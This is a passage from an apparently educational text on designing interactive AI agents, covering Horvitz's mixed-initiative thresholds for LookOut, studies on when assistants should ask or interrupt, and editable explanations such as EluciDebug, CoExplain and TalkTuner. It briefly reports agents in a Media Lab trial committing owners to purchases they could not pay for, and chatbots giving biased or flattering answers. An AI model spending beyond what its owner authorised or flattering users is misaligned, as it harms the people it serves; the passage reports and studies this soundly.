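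Shneiderman had also shifted his position. He accepted adaptive algorithms beneath a predictable interface, and he expected Firefly's method of comparing people's ratings to become important in many fields. But when he searched the Firefly website for agents, he found only a "quite lovely" interface where users made choices by clicking. Maes replied that the agent was there, tracking preferences and making recommendations out of sight. They were describing the same program and disagreed mostly about whether to call it an agent.

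Maes also suggested combining her work with Shneiderman's. FilmFinder could keep its chart and sliders while an agent learned which films a user tended to pick and highlighted the parts of the chart likely to interest that user. The user could ignore the highlights, and every film would stay in place, avoiding the problem Shneiderman saw in menus that rearrange themselves.

### What still divided them

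Shneiderman thought that talk of autonomous agents undermines responsibility, while Maes thought agents raised no problem of responsibility that other software doesn't. The Media Lab trial shows how the problem can arise whatever people call the program. Some guests' agents bought more than their owners could pay for. A few guests had misunderstood how their agents negotiated, others had counted on sales that came too late, and some had assumed they would get credit. The designers were partly responsible, because they had given the agents no information about their owners' funds. Someone running four agents can commit to spending more than she has even if each purchase is reasonable. Shneiderman wanted designers to focus more on showing users what their agents are doing, and a running total of possible spending would have helped here.

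Maes and Shneiderman agreed about human-like presentation in most existing products but not about the principle. Maes said that the most successful agents were practically invisible, and in an interview with the website Edge she described personification as a separate choice for the designer. Shneiderman opposed it altogether because he believed that it deceives users and takes away their sense of having done the job themselves. Users need to know how far to rely on a program's recommendations, and a designer might use a face to show them. Maxims, an email program from the Media Lab, recommended which messages to read, delete or file, and displayed a cartoon face that lit up when the program's confidence was high and looked doubtful when it was low. A coloured bar could show the same information without a face.

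They also disagreed about whether software can work out what people want. In his statement for the debate, Shneiderman doubted that a computer could easily determine a user's intentions, or that a vague description of their goals would usually be enough. Maes's example of the car mechanic doesn't answer this doubt, because nearly everyone who brings in a broken car wants the same thing. Someone who opens five pages about scuba diving may be planning a holiday or helping a child with homework, and Letizia would collect the same keywords in either case.

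Kasbah avoids this difficulty by asking its users for explicit instructions. In Project Deal, the AI interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the agents had to infer the rest. One agent correctly inferred its owner's taste but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which a single question would have prevented.

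## The case for sharing the initiative

A question can prevent a mistake like the second snowboard, but an agent that asks about everything saves its owner no attention. Its designer therefore needs a rule for when a question is worth asking. In 1999, two years after Maes and Shneiderman's debate, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed such a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. He wanted to combine automation with direct manipulation. He thought designers should not use clever reasoning to patch a bad interface, but they also should not make people do by hand what a program could do much faster.

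His example was LookOut, a program that helps people schedule meetings. For each email, it chooses whether to wait, ask the user or act. The level of automation therefore changes from one message to the next.

### How LookOut works

LookOut ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. Without it, someone who received an invitation had to open the calendar, find the right day, enter the times and type a subject. A colleague might write on Monday evening, "Could we have lunch tomorrow to go over the budget?", and the recipient might not open the email until Tuesday morning.

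LookOut first estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something or see her calendar. It uses a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It keeps learning from whether the user opens her calendar soon after reading a message.

LookOut then compares the probability with two thresholds. Below the lower one it does nothing, though she can still start it by clicking an icon. Between the two, it asks whether she wants an appointment. Above the upper one, it goes ahead without asking.

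To make the appointment, LookOut searches the message for a date and time. It counts from the day the colleague sent the message, so it interprets "tomorrow" as Tuesday, and it is programmed with a rough time for lunch. It opens the calendar and fills in an appointment, which the user can edit and save. If the colleague had only suggested meeting "next week", LookOut would have shown the user the whole week and let her pick a time.

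Even when LookOut acts without asking, it produces only a draft, which is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A wrong guess loses her a few seconds and usually leaves her near the right place in the calendar. A program that accepted the invitation on her behalf would need to be much more likely to be right.

LookOut also delays its offer until the user has had time to read the message. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they began scheduling, and found that the time rose with the message's length and then levelled off. Users could keep the default delay, have LookOut learn their reading habits, or set a fixed delay.

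In one optional mode, an animated character asks the questions aloud. If the user says "go away", it nods and disappears, and if the user doesn't answer, it makes an apologetic gesture and leaves. Shneiderman would have objected to the character, but users can choose ordinary dialog boxes instead, or switch off the automatic help.

Horvitz did not report any test of whether LookOut saved people time. Microsoft never released it as a product, according to Mutlu's 2026 university lecture slides, *AI as Design Material*. But Mutlu finds the same pattern in later software such as Google Maps, which reroutes drivers around a closed road, offers them a route that saves five minutes, and otherwise just shows the traffic.

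### The purposes of the twelve principles

Horvitz set out twelve principles for designing systems that share the initiative with users. Mutlu groups them by what a designer should check: whether acting is worthwhile, whether the system knows enough, whether the moment is right, and whether the user stays in control.

Automated action is worthwhile if it does something clearly better than the user could by hand and its expected benefits outweigh its expected drawbacks. To estimate these, the system has to track how uncertain it is about the user's goal. It can reduce that uncertainty by asking the user, or allow for it by doing something less precise, as LookOut does when it shows a whole week of the calendar.

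The right moment for the system to step in depends on what the user is paying attention to. Under this heading, Mutlu also includes polite behavior and ways of limiting the harm from mistakes, such as a question that disappears if nobody answers it.

To control the service, users need a quick way to start it, stop it and correct its results. Mutlu counts the system's memory and learning as part of control too, since a user who corrects a program also teaches it. But learning can also reduce control. LookOut may treat an email differently next month because of what it has learned by then, which is the kind of surprise Shneiderman disliked in adaptive menus. Horvitz let users decide when LookOut should learn.

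### The threshold for acting

The central principle, weighing benefits against harms, can be written as a formula. LookOut can act or not act (A or ¬A), and the user either has the goal of scheduling something or doesn't (G or ¬G). Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. For example, u(A,¬G) is the utility when LookOut covers her email with a calendar and she doesn't want to schedule anything.

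Let p be the probability that she has the goal, given the text of the email. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

waiting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

LookOut should act when the first is larger. The threshold p* is the probability at which they are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives:

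p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when she wants help. The bracket on the right is the harm of acting when she doesn't. Solving for p* gives:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold is therefore the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. If the harm and the benefit are equal, LookOut should act when the probability is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should act only above 0.9.

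Suppose that scheduling an appointment has a utility of 1 if the user wants it and 0.2 if she doesn't, while doing nothing has a utility of 0 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't. The benefit of acting when she wants the appointment is then 1, and the harm of acting when she doesn't is 0.8. The system should therefore act only if the probability that she wants the appointment is above 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44.

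### Asking as a third option

Horvitz then added the option of asking, written D for dialog. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted appointment. When she does want one, though, a question is slower than simply making it. Suppose that u(D,G) is 0.8 and u(D,¬G) is 0.7. The three expected utilities are then:

waiting: 1 − p

asking: 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

acting: p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

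Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.27. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.2 + 0.8p, which gives p = 0.71. LookOut should wait when p is below 0.27, ask when it is between 0.27 and 0.71, and act when it is above 0.71.

These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. Suppose u(A,¬G) therefore falls from 0.2 to 0 and everything else stays the same. The expected utility of acting is then p, and the upper threshold rises to 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78.

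| Probability | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice | Act, if she is concentrating | Best choice, if she is concentrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.36 | Wait | 0.20 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Ask | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.80 | Act | 0.75 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.92 | Act | 0.90 | Act |

At a probability of 0.75, LookOut would normally make the appointment, but it asks if she is concentrating.

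This result assumes that the utility of asking a question stays fixed, but a question can also break her concentration. If u(D,¬G) also fell, from 0.7 to 0.5, the upper threshold would return to 0.71 and LookOut would act at 0.75 after all. The lower threshold would rise to 0.38, so LookOut would also leave her alone more often. The formula is a sensible guide only if someone has estimated all six utilities for her situation.

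### Where the numbers come from

The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means the user should want to schedule something for about 75% of the emails given a probability of 0.75. If she wants to for only half of them, LookOut will act when it should ask. With the original utilities, that lowers the expected utility for each such email from 0.75 to 0.60.

In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule for assistants built on language models. The assistant had to offer help or stay silent at each step in recordings of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Their threshold is also the penalty for an unwanted offer divided by a sum of penalties, except that the penalty for staying silent counts for less when the user probably doesn't need help.

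With uncalibrated probabilities, this rule did worse than offering help whenever the model's probability exceeded 0.5. The rule scored 70 and the fixed threshold scored 81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of offers that were wanted with the share of wanted offers that the assistant made. A simpler version of the rule, which ignored the user's need, scored 47.

Fu and colleagues blame poor calibration. That is probably part of the reason, but F1 ignores the costs that the rule is meant to balance, so it isn't an entirely fair test. The researchers then trained a model to estimate the probabilities better and corrected its remaining bias. Of the full system's offers, 23% were unwanted, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. A panel of language models judged which offers people would want, and its judgments matched those of human volunteers on 89%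 of a sample.

The utilities are harder to check, because nobody can tell from a record of a user's actions how much an interruption bothered her. They also change over time. Fu and colleagues assume they are fixed, but acknowledge that missing a chance to help matters more near a deadline, and that an unwanted offer matters less when someone is visibly stuck.

LookOut came with default utilities but let users enter their own. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, which is easier, although any pair of thresholds implies something about the user's utilities. A user who wants LookOut always to ask before acting can set the upper threshold to its maximum. These settings are a control panel of the kind Shneiderman recommended.

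A threshold of 0.8 means little, however, to someone who doesn't know which of her emails score above it. LookOut partly solved this problem. In manual mode, it could put a red tick on its icon whenever it would have acted in automatic mode, and she could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. After watching for a week, she would have a fair idea of what automatic mode would do.

Some actions shouldn't depend on such a calculation, because the threshold falls towards zero as the benefit in the formula grows. If a program rates the benefit of a wanted purchase at 99 times the harm of an unwanted one, it will buy whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that its owner wants the item. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's method to agents built on language models, therefore argues that no benefit, however large, can make up for a lack of permission. The designer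 has to rule out unauthorised actions before the program compares the rest.

### What a question is worth

Horvitz used the same pair of utilities for every question a system might ask. But a question is useful only if the answer might change what the system does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that estimates how useful a question would be. It lists several things the user might mean and predicts the user's answer under each. It then estimates how much the answer could improve its action, and asks only if that improvement exceeds a penalty for asking. Otherwise it acts at once.

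In one test, REVOIR planned cooking tasks, such as making an omelette, for someone with unstated preferences, like using non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In another test, where the task was to answer ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when the user could correct its answer afterwards. An easy correction can therefore replace a question, which is another reason to give the user an editable draft.

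Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their method "myopic" because it looks only one step ahead. Horvitz's calculation has the same weakness. Suppose LookOut gives 20 emails a probability of 0.5 in one day. Asking is the best choice for each email taken separately, so LookOut asks 20 times. The user may well be tired of the questions by the tenth. If her annoyance lowers both utilities of asking by 0.2, asking is no longer the best choice at any probability, but LookOut will keep asking unless someone changes the utilities.

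A cruder remedy is to limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, did this with eight language models working as customer-service agents. They counted each question as using one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary. For example, an agent doesn't need to ask a customer to confirm her only order, but it does need to ask her to approve a replacement, because only she can do that.

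| Questions allowed per task | Attention cost saved | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Telling them to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by only 16%. A rule that weighed the information expected from a question against the attention it would require produced no reduction.

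That last result may not count against Horvitz's approach, because the rule measured how much an answer would reveal about the user rather than how much it would improve the outcome. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise such measures for this reason. Neither group has tested REVOIR against a fixed limit.

The quality of a model's questions also matters more than their number. On telecoms problems, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points out of 100 from asking, whereas the newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A limit of one question would therefore hurt a customer more if her agent asks good questions.

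Both groups used language models to play the users. A simulated user doesn't get tired of questions or uninstall the program, so these experiments can't show how quickly a person would lose patience. The closest evidence comes from two human annotators who compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time.

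An assistant's clarifying questions may also make people less inclined to check its work, because it seems to have understood them. In a user study, *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood and requested fewer changes afterwards. The questions also changed how they engaged with the answer and relied on it. Designers who measure only the time people spend answering questions will miss any drop in checking.

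### Finding the right moment

Some of the best evidence on real interruptions comes from studies of software developers. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added unrequested suggestions to a JetBrains programming tool. A small notice offered to help improve the code, and the developer could open, dismiss or ignore it. Fifteen professionals used the tool in their ordinary work for five days, and it made 229 offers in that time.

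| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved as finished) a set of changes | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Most developers didn't want help after declining an edit, and one said the offers felt "like advertisement". The designers had reasonably guessed that a declined edit meant the developer still needed help. Offers after a commit did better, perhaps because the developers had finished a piece of work and were ready to review it.

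The study doesn't isolate the effect of timing, though, because the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the tool offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down. To separate the effect of timing from that of content, researchers would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

Developers also responded faster to suggestions the tool started than to ones they had requested, averaging 45 seconds compared with 101. Kuo and colleagues think this suggests that the unrequested suggestions fit the developers' thinking better. But people may request help with harder problems, and a quick response could also be careless. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

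An earlier study of programmers, *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), recorded 398 offers of help. Programmers took up 53% of them and ignored 35%, while 12% disrupted their work. Programmers responded well to offers made after they changed several lines or ran the program. They responded poorly to offers made after they completed a block of code, and ignored about half of these. Many of these offers only acknowledged the code and asked if the programmer needed anything else. Offers made at a natural break evidently still need to be useful.

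In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people playing a game complained about a helper that commented after every move. One said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Several of them liked the explanations they had asked for. Horvitz's formula could represent this with a low utility for unwanted help, but players may not want help even when they are stuck, since solving the problem is the point of the game.

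The helper reminded its researchers of Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office. The comparison is awkward for Horvitz, who had worked on Lumiere, a forerunner of LookOut that used probability and expected utility to work out when people needed help with software. *The Lumiere Project* reports that Lumiere prototypes were the basis for parts of the Office Assistant in Office 97, but having a theory of when to interrupt did not guarantee that the product would interrupt well.

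### Microsoft's eighteen guidelines

Twenty years after his paper, Horvitz and 12 colleagues published a broader set of 18 guidelines for products that use AI in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019). Eight of the guidelines correspond to his principles. Under the new rules, for example, designers should time services to fit the user's task and make them easy to start, dismiss and correct.

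"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" leaves out Eric Horvitz's principle of weighing costs against benefits, because designers can't apply it by changing the interface alone. The people who build the model have to apply it. The omission is practical, but it means a designer can follow all 18 guidelines without learning how confident her product must be before it acts.

Amershi and colleagues condensed 168 recommendations from research papers, articles and company guidance into 20 guidelines. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of these in 13 products and features, and cut the list to 18. Next, 49 design practitioners each examined a feature of one of 20 popular products, such as a music recommender or a voice assistant. They reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it violated one. They rated another 89 cases neutral, and judged in 106 that the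 guideline didn't apply. Finally, the team rewrote nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

This process shows that practitioners can understand the guidelines and recognise them in many kinds of product, but not that following them makes a product better. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, where they asked people to compare products that followed a guideline with products that violated it. Their surveys measured people's perceptions rather than how well they worked with a product.

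One of the most frequently violated guidelines was to make clear why the system did what it did. A practitioner testing a navigation app complained that it always called its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria. None of Horvitz's twelve principles requires this kind of explanation. LookOut showed its user what it was about to do, but not which words in the email had led it to act. If it keeps opening her calendar when she reads a restaurant's newsletter, she can raise the threshold, but that will also stop some of the help she wants. To fix the mistake itself, she would need to know that LookOut is reacting to the word "lunch" and have a way to tell it not to.

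## The case for explanations that users can correct

Some designers would have LookOut list the words behind its guess and let the user cross out "lunch" on that list, so she could understand the guess and correct the program in one place.

### Why, why not, what if and how to

Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who study how people make sense of systems that act on sensor data, sorted the questions people ask about such systems into types. Four of them apply readily to a refused mortgage:

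| Type | The loan officer's question |
|---|---|
| Why | Why did the software refuse this customer? |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve her? |
| What if | What would it decide if her repayments were $300 lower? |
| How to | What would have to change for it to approve her? |

Prospective interfaces answer the last two before the decision. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a system at work, along with one of several types of explanation, and then tested how well they understood it. People who were told why the system did something understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it didn't do something else understood it less well, but still performed adequately.

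In a companion paper of the same year, *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, Lim and Dey asked people what they would want to know about four real applications, and found that demand for information depended on the circumstances. Both papers were about understanding, and a participant who discovered that the system had a bad reason for its decision could do nothing about it.

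### Explanatory debugging

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) present a system that explains each prediction and lets the user correct it by editing the explanation. They call this debugging because a user trying to change what a program has learned is doing much the same job as a programmer looking for a fault.

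In one example, an engineer named Alice wants her email program to sort messages from her colleague Bob, putting those about hockey in the "sports" folder and those about work in the "project" folder. With an ordinary learning system, she would drag one of Bob's hockey messages to "sports" and hope the system learned to sort by topic rather than by sender. By the time it had seen enough examples, the hockey season might be over. If she could see the list of words the system uses, she could add "hockey" to it.

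Kulesza and colleagues give seven principles for such a system. The first three in the table are about explaining, and the other four are about correcting.

| Principle | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Be sound | Describe the model as it is, not a simpler one |
| Be complete | Leave out nothing that the model uses |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation concrete and short enough to read |
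| Be actionable | Let users make corrections in the explanation itself |
| Be reversible | Let users undo a change that made things worse |
| Always honour feedback | Make sure that each correction counts |
| Show incremental changes | Show the effect of each correction, even a small one |

The more complete an explanation is, the harder it is to keep brief. A designer could explain a model that uses 10,000 words by listing the ten most important, but the list would be incomplete. She could explain a neural network as if it were a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, but that would describe a different model. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a model simple enough to explain in full.

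Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two topics. It uses naive Bayes, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in each topic, then multiplies these probabilities for the words in a new message. Naive Bayes can use any number of words, but EluciDebug starts with ten because adding more did not improve its accuracy in the researchers' tests.

When a user selects a message, one panel explains the prediction by showing the words that affected it. Each word's colour shows which topic it suggests, and its size shows how strongly. Below the words, a bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds, because the method is also more likely to predict the bigger folder.

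Users make corrections in another panel, which lists every word the classifier uses. Each word has two bars, one per topic, and users can drag either bar up or down. They can also delete words or add new ones, and as they type a new word, they see how many messages contain it. After each change, arrows mark the predictions whose confidence has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks the messages whose predicted topic has changed. Users can undo as many changes as they like.

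When a user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug adds imaginary occurrences of that word to the topic's count. As she files more messages, the real occurrences would gradually outweigh the imaginary ones and weaken her correction, so EluciDebug keeps recalculating the imaginary ones to preserve the proportion she chose.

### One correction, worked through

Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, and the classifier has these probabilities for two words:

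| Word | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| puck | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| pitch | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A message arrives that contains each word once. The classifier multiplies the probabilities for each topic:

hockey: 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004

baseball: 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003

Hockey's share of the total is 0.0004 / 0.0007, or 57%, so the message goes into the hockey folder. But the sender is a baseball fan who thinks hitting a fast pitch is harder than stopping a puck. The user sees that "pitch" counts for too little and doubles its weight for baseball, from 0.03 to 0.06. Baseball's score rises to 0.0006, which is 60% of the new total.

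This leaves out a small side effect. A topic's word probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising the probability of "pitch" in the baseball topic slightly lowers the probability of every other word in it, including "puck". With that adjustment, the result is about 59%.

Folder size can outweigh the user's correction. If the hockey folder held twice as many messages, hockey's score would double to 0.0008, and the message would be classified as hockey again, with 57% probability. A user who had looked only at the words would not know why.

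### What people did with EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word bars, which they could teach only by filing messages in the right folder. Everyone began with ten sorted messages about hockey and baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible.

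The people with the full program added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted 18.3. They filed 47 messages, while the other group filed 182. Each of their actions raised the classifier's F1 score by 0.34 percentage points, about twice the other group's 0.16. They finished with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other group (on a scale from 0 to 1), and didn't find the task more work than the other group did.

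The advantage of the group with explanations depended on the classifier using only a few words. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the filed messages, the group without explanations scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. It had supplied almost four times as many examples, and the classifier could learn more from them with a full vocabulary. Editing words is therefore a good way to teach a system when examples are scarce or the user is in a hurry. Where filing messages is quick, teaching by example alone may work better. People with word bars also seemed less willing to file messages, and three of them filed none.

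To measure understanding, the researchers asked everyone to predict how a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages, and why. The group with the full program scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the other group's 10.4. About three quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious link to a topic, such as ordinary words that happened to appear in the training messages. But the researchers gave only the first group a list of the classifier's important words to use during the test. The difference may therefore reflect people's ability to read such a list as much as what they had learned about how the classifier works.

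Neither group understood the effect of folder size. The people with the full program scored 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it, although the bar chart had been on their screens for half an hour. They couldn't adjust the chart, which may be one reason they ignored it.

The study also can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of corrections, because the comparison group could neither see the word list nor edit it. Kulesza and colleagues suspected that explanations alone would frustrate people, who would see what was wrong without being able to fix it. Testing that would take a third group that could see the word list but not edit it.

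### Rewriting a model's rules

A 2026 experiment that Lim worked on included such a group. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExplain, which shows a neural network's reasoning as a flowchart. Users can insert, change or delete boxes. In a model that predicts income, for example, one box might test whether a person works at least 40 hours a week.

CoExplain produces the flowchart by training a decision tree to imitate the network's predictions. Getting an edit back into the network is harder, and the program does it by building a new network from the edited flowchart. Suppose the user writes that people have a high income if they have a degree and work at least 40 hours. Each test becomes a pair of neurons, one giving about 1 when the test passes and the other giving about 1 when it fails. To combine two tests with "and", the network adds their outputs, subtracts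 1 and treats anything negative as 0:

both tests pass: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1

only one passes: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0

If several paths through the flowchart lead to the same prediction, the network adds them up and caps the total at 1. Because the user's rule is now a network, ordinary training can improve it.

She can have CoExplain make that improvement by adjusting only the numbers, perhaps changing 40 hours to 43, or by reorganising the whole flowchart. She uses two sliders to set how closely the new version must match her predictions and her structure, and she can accept all or part of it. The researchers added these features after watching 14 students write rules by hand. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate rules they were given, but they had trouble choosing the numbers.

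In the main study, 43 people recruited through a university mailing list worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read the flowchart, 14 could edit it by hand and 14 used CoExplain. To set up a disagreement, the researchers trained the AI on one part of the data and gave the participants guideline rules drawn from another. The participants then predicted the AI's answers, first without the flowchart and then with it.

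| | Read only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the AI's answer: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Correctly predicted the AI's answer: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Correctly predicted the AI's answer: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
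| Minutes spent editing | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

The first three rows show the scores with the flowchart in view. Chen and colleagues attribute the editors' higher scores to active learning, since people remember what they have worked out for themselves. A simpler explanation is that the editors were predicting a model they had largely written. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." They had replaced the original model with one they already understood, which may be all that some users want, but they did not necessarily understand the original any better than the readers did.

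Hand-editing lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 19 points compared with the untouched model. With CoExplain, the loss was about half as large. The pattern was reversed on the guideline data, although the overall difference between the three groups there was not statistically significant. If a bank's customers have changed since it trained its model, and its loan officers know how, the officers' edits could improve the model, but edits based on a mistaken view of the change would damage it.

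Editing may also be quicker than supplying examples. On the heart disease data, CoExplain users brought the model closer to the guidelines in under three and a half minutes. The researchers estimated that a person would have to label 148 cases, taking about 16 minutes, to get the same result. They simulated the labelling, so the 16 minutes is a rough figure.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

EluciDebug and CoExplain work with lists of words and tables of numbers. A language model has no such list to show, but researchers can use its activations, the internal numbers that DimSteer's sliders adjust, to read some of what it has inferred. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that uses these readings to show users what the model has inferred about them.

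They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read four things from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model: the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training data was thousands of conversations in which language models played users of different kinds. The panel shows the chatbot's current guess for each attribute and how confident it is. Users can pin a value, for example by setting gender to male at 100%, and have the chatbot answer again. TalkTuner changes the guess by adding a fixed set of numbers, v, to the activations:

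new activations = old activations + N × v

N sets the strength of the change. In tests with 30 questions per attribute, the answers shifted in the expected direction 93% to 100% of the time. Some shifts were troubling. When someone asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

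Nineteen people then used the chatbot to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). When the panel was wrong about a user, it often still correctly showed how the chatbot had classified them. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman.

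Participants wanted to see the panel and use its controls, rating both at about 6 out of 7. Some said they preferred pinning a value to typing out a long description of themselves. Nearly half found biased answers by changing the settings. One participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Seven people worried about their privacy, though one pointed out that without the panel they wouldn't have known what the chatbot had inferred.

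Most participants were highly educated and had a background in science or technology. The researchers designed the study to gather reactions rather than measure benefits. The study shows that people will use such a panel and can find faults with it, but not that they get better advice.

Later projects have mostly developed either the controls or the display. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the controls. It describes a chatbot with a slider that runs, for example, from "budget" to "luxury". Moving the slider changes the model's activations without changing the user's question. The researchers compared this version with one that asks people to choose between sample answers beforehand, and with one that adjusts in the background according to how people respond. In a study of 14 people, the steerable chatbots showed some promise of matching people's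 preferences better than typed requests alone. Participants differed in how much control they wanted and how much they wanted to see.

A display can be useful even without controls. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn tracked six traits of a chatbot, such as flattery and toxicity, and updated a chart of them after every message. They randomly assigned 246 people to see this chart, a fixed one or none, then asked them to rate the chatbot's traits. People with the changing chart came closest to the measured values, and the charts also reduced overconfidence. However, the charts displayed those same measured values, so the result partly shows that people believed what they saw. Participants couldn't edit the chart, and could change the chatbot's behaviour only by writing different messages.

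### Corrections that reach too far

The user who doubled the weight of "pitch" fixed one message but also changed the result for every other message that contains "pitch" and "puck" once each, including one from a hockey club about its sales pitch for a new rink. This is a form of overfitting, where a model fits a few cases so closely that it does worse on others. EluciDebug's grey backgrounds show her which messages have switched topic, but she still has to read them to check whether the new topic is correct.

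Kulesza and colleagues insisted on the undo button because people's corrections had made predictions worse in some earlier studies. The stakes are low with email because the user soon finds a misfiled message, knows where it belongs, and is the only person it inconveniences.

A loan officer has none of these protections. Suppose she thinks one customer is creditworthy and reduces the weight of existing debts in the bank's model. The customer gets her mortgage, but so do other applicants whose debts are too heavy. The officer may not see the consequences for years, and other people will bear them. She should correct the customer's record instead, for example by telling the software that the customer has paid off her car loan. That change affects only one application, and the officer can check it against a bank statement. Designers could let anyone make that kind of correction and ask for much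 more evidence before letting someone change a weight.

CoExplain can catch some bad edits by checking them against data, but people may defer to it too easily. Participants accepted about 90% of its suggested changes. One kept trying to use a house's age to predict its price. After the program repeatedly removed age, the participant wondered whether to "just follow the AI". The program may well have been right to remove it, but users who give in because they are tired of repeating their edits no longer contribute the knowledge that the designers wanted from them.

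### Explanations that don't match the model

An edit does what the user expects only if the explanation describes what the model computes. EluciDebug meets this condition because its word bars show the model's own numbers. CoExplain's flowchart approximates a neural network and agreed with it on about 97% of cases. Variations in that agreement had no clear effect on how well people edited. But these networks had only about 150 neurons and four or five inputs, and the researchers limited the flowcharts to four levels so that people could read them. A flowchart that approximated a much larger model would have to be either far longer or less accurate.

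The difficulty is greater with language models. Chen and colleagues found that the probes best at reading TalkTuner's estimate of a user were not the best at changing it, so they trained a second set for the controls. The bar that shows "male, 80%" and the arrow that pins it therefore rely on somewhat different numbers inside the model. This may not matter to users, since the answers did change as expected, but it means that a probe that reads the model well will not necessarily be good for controlling it.

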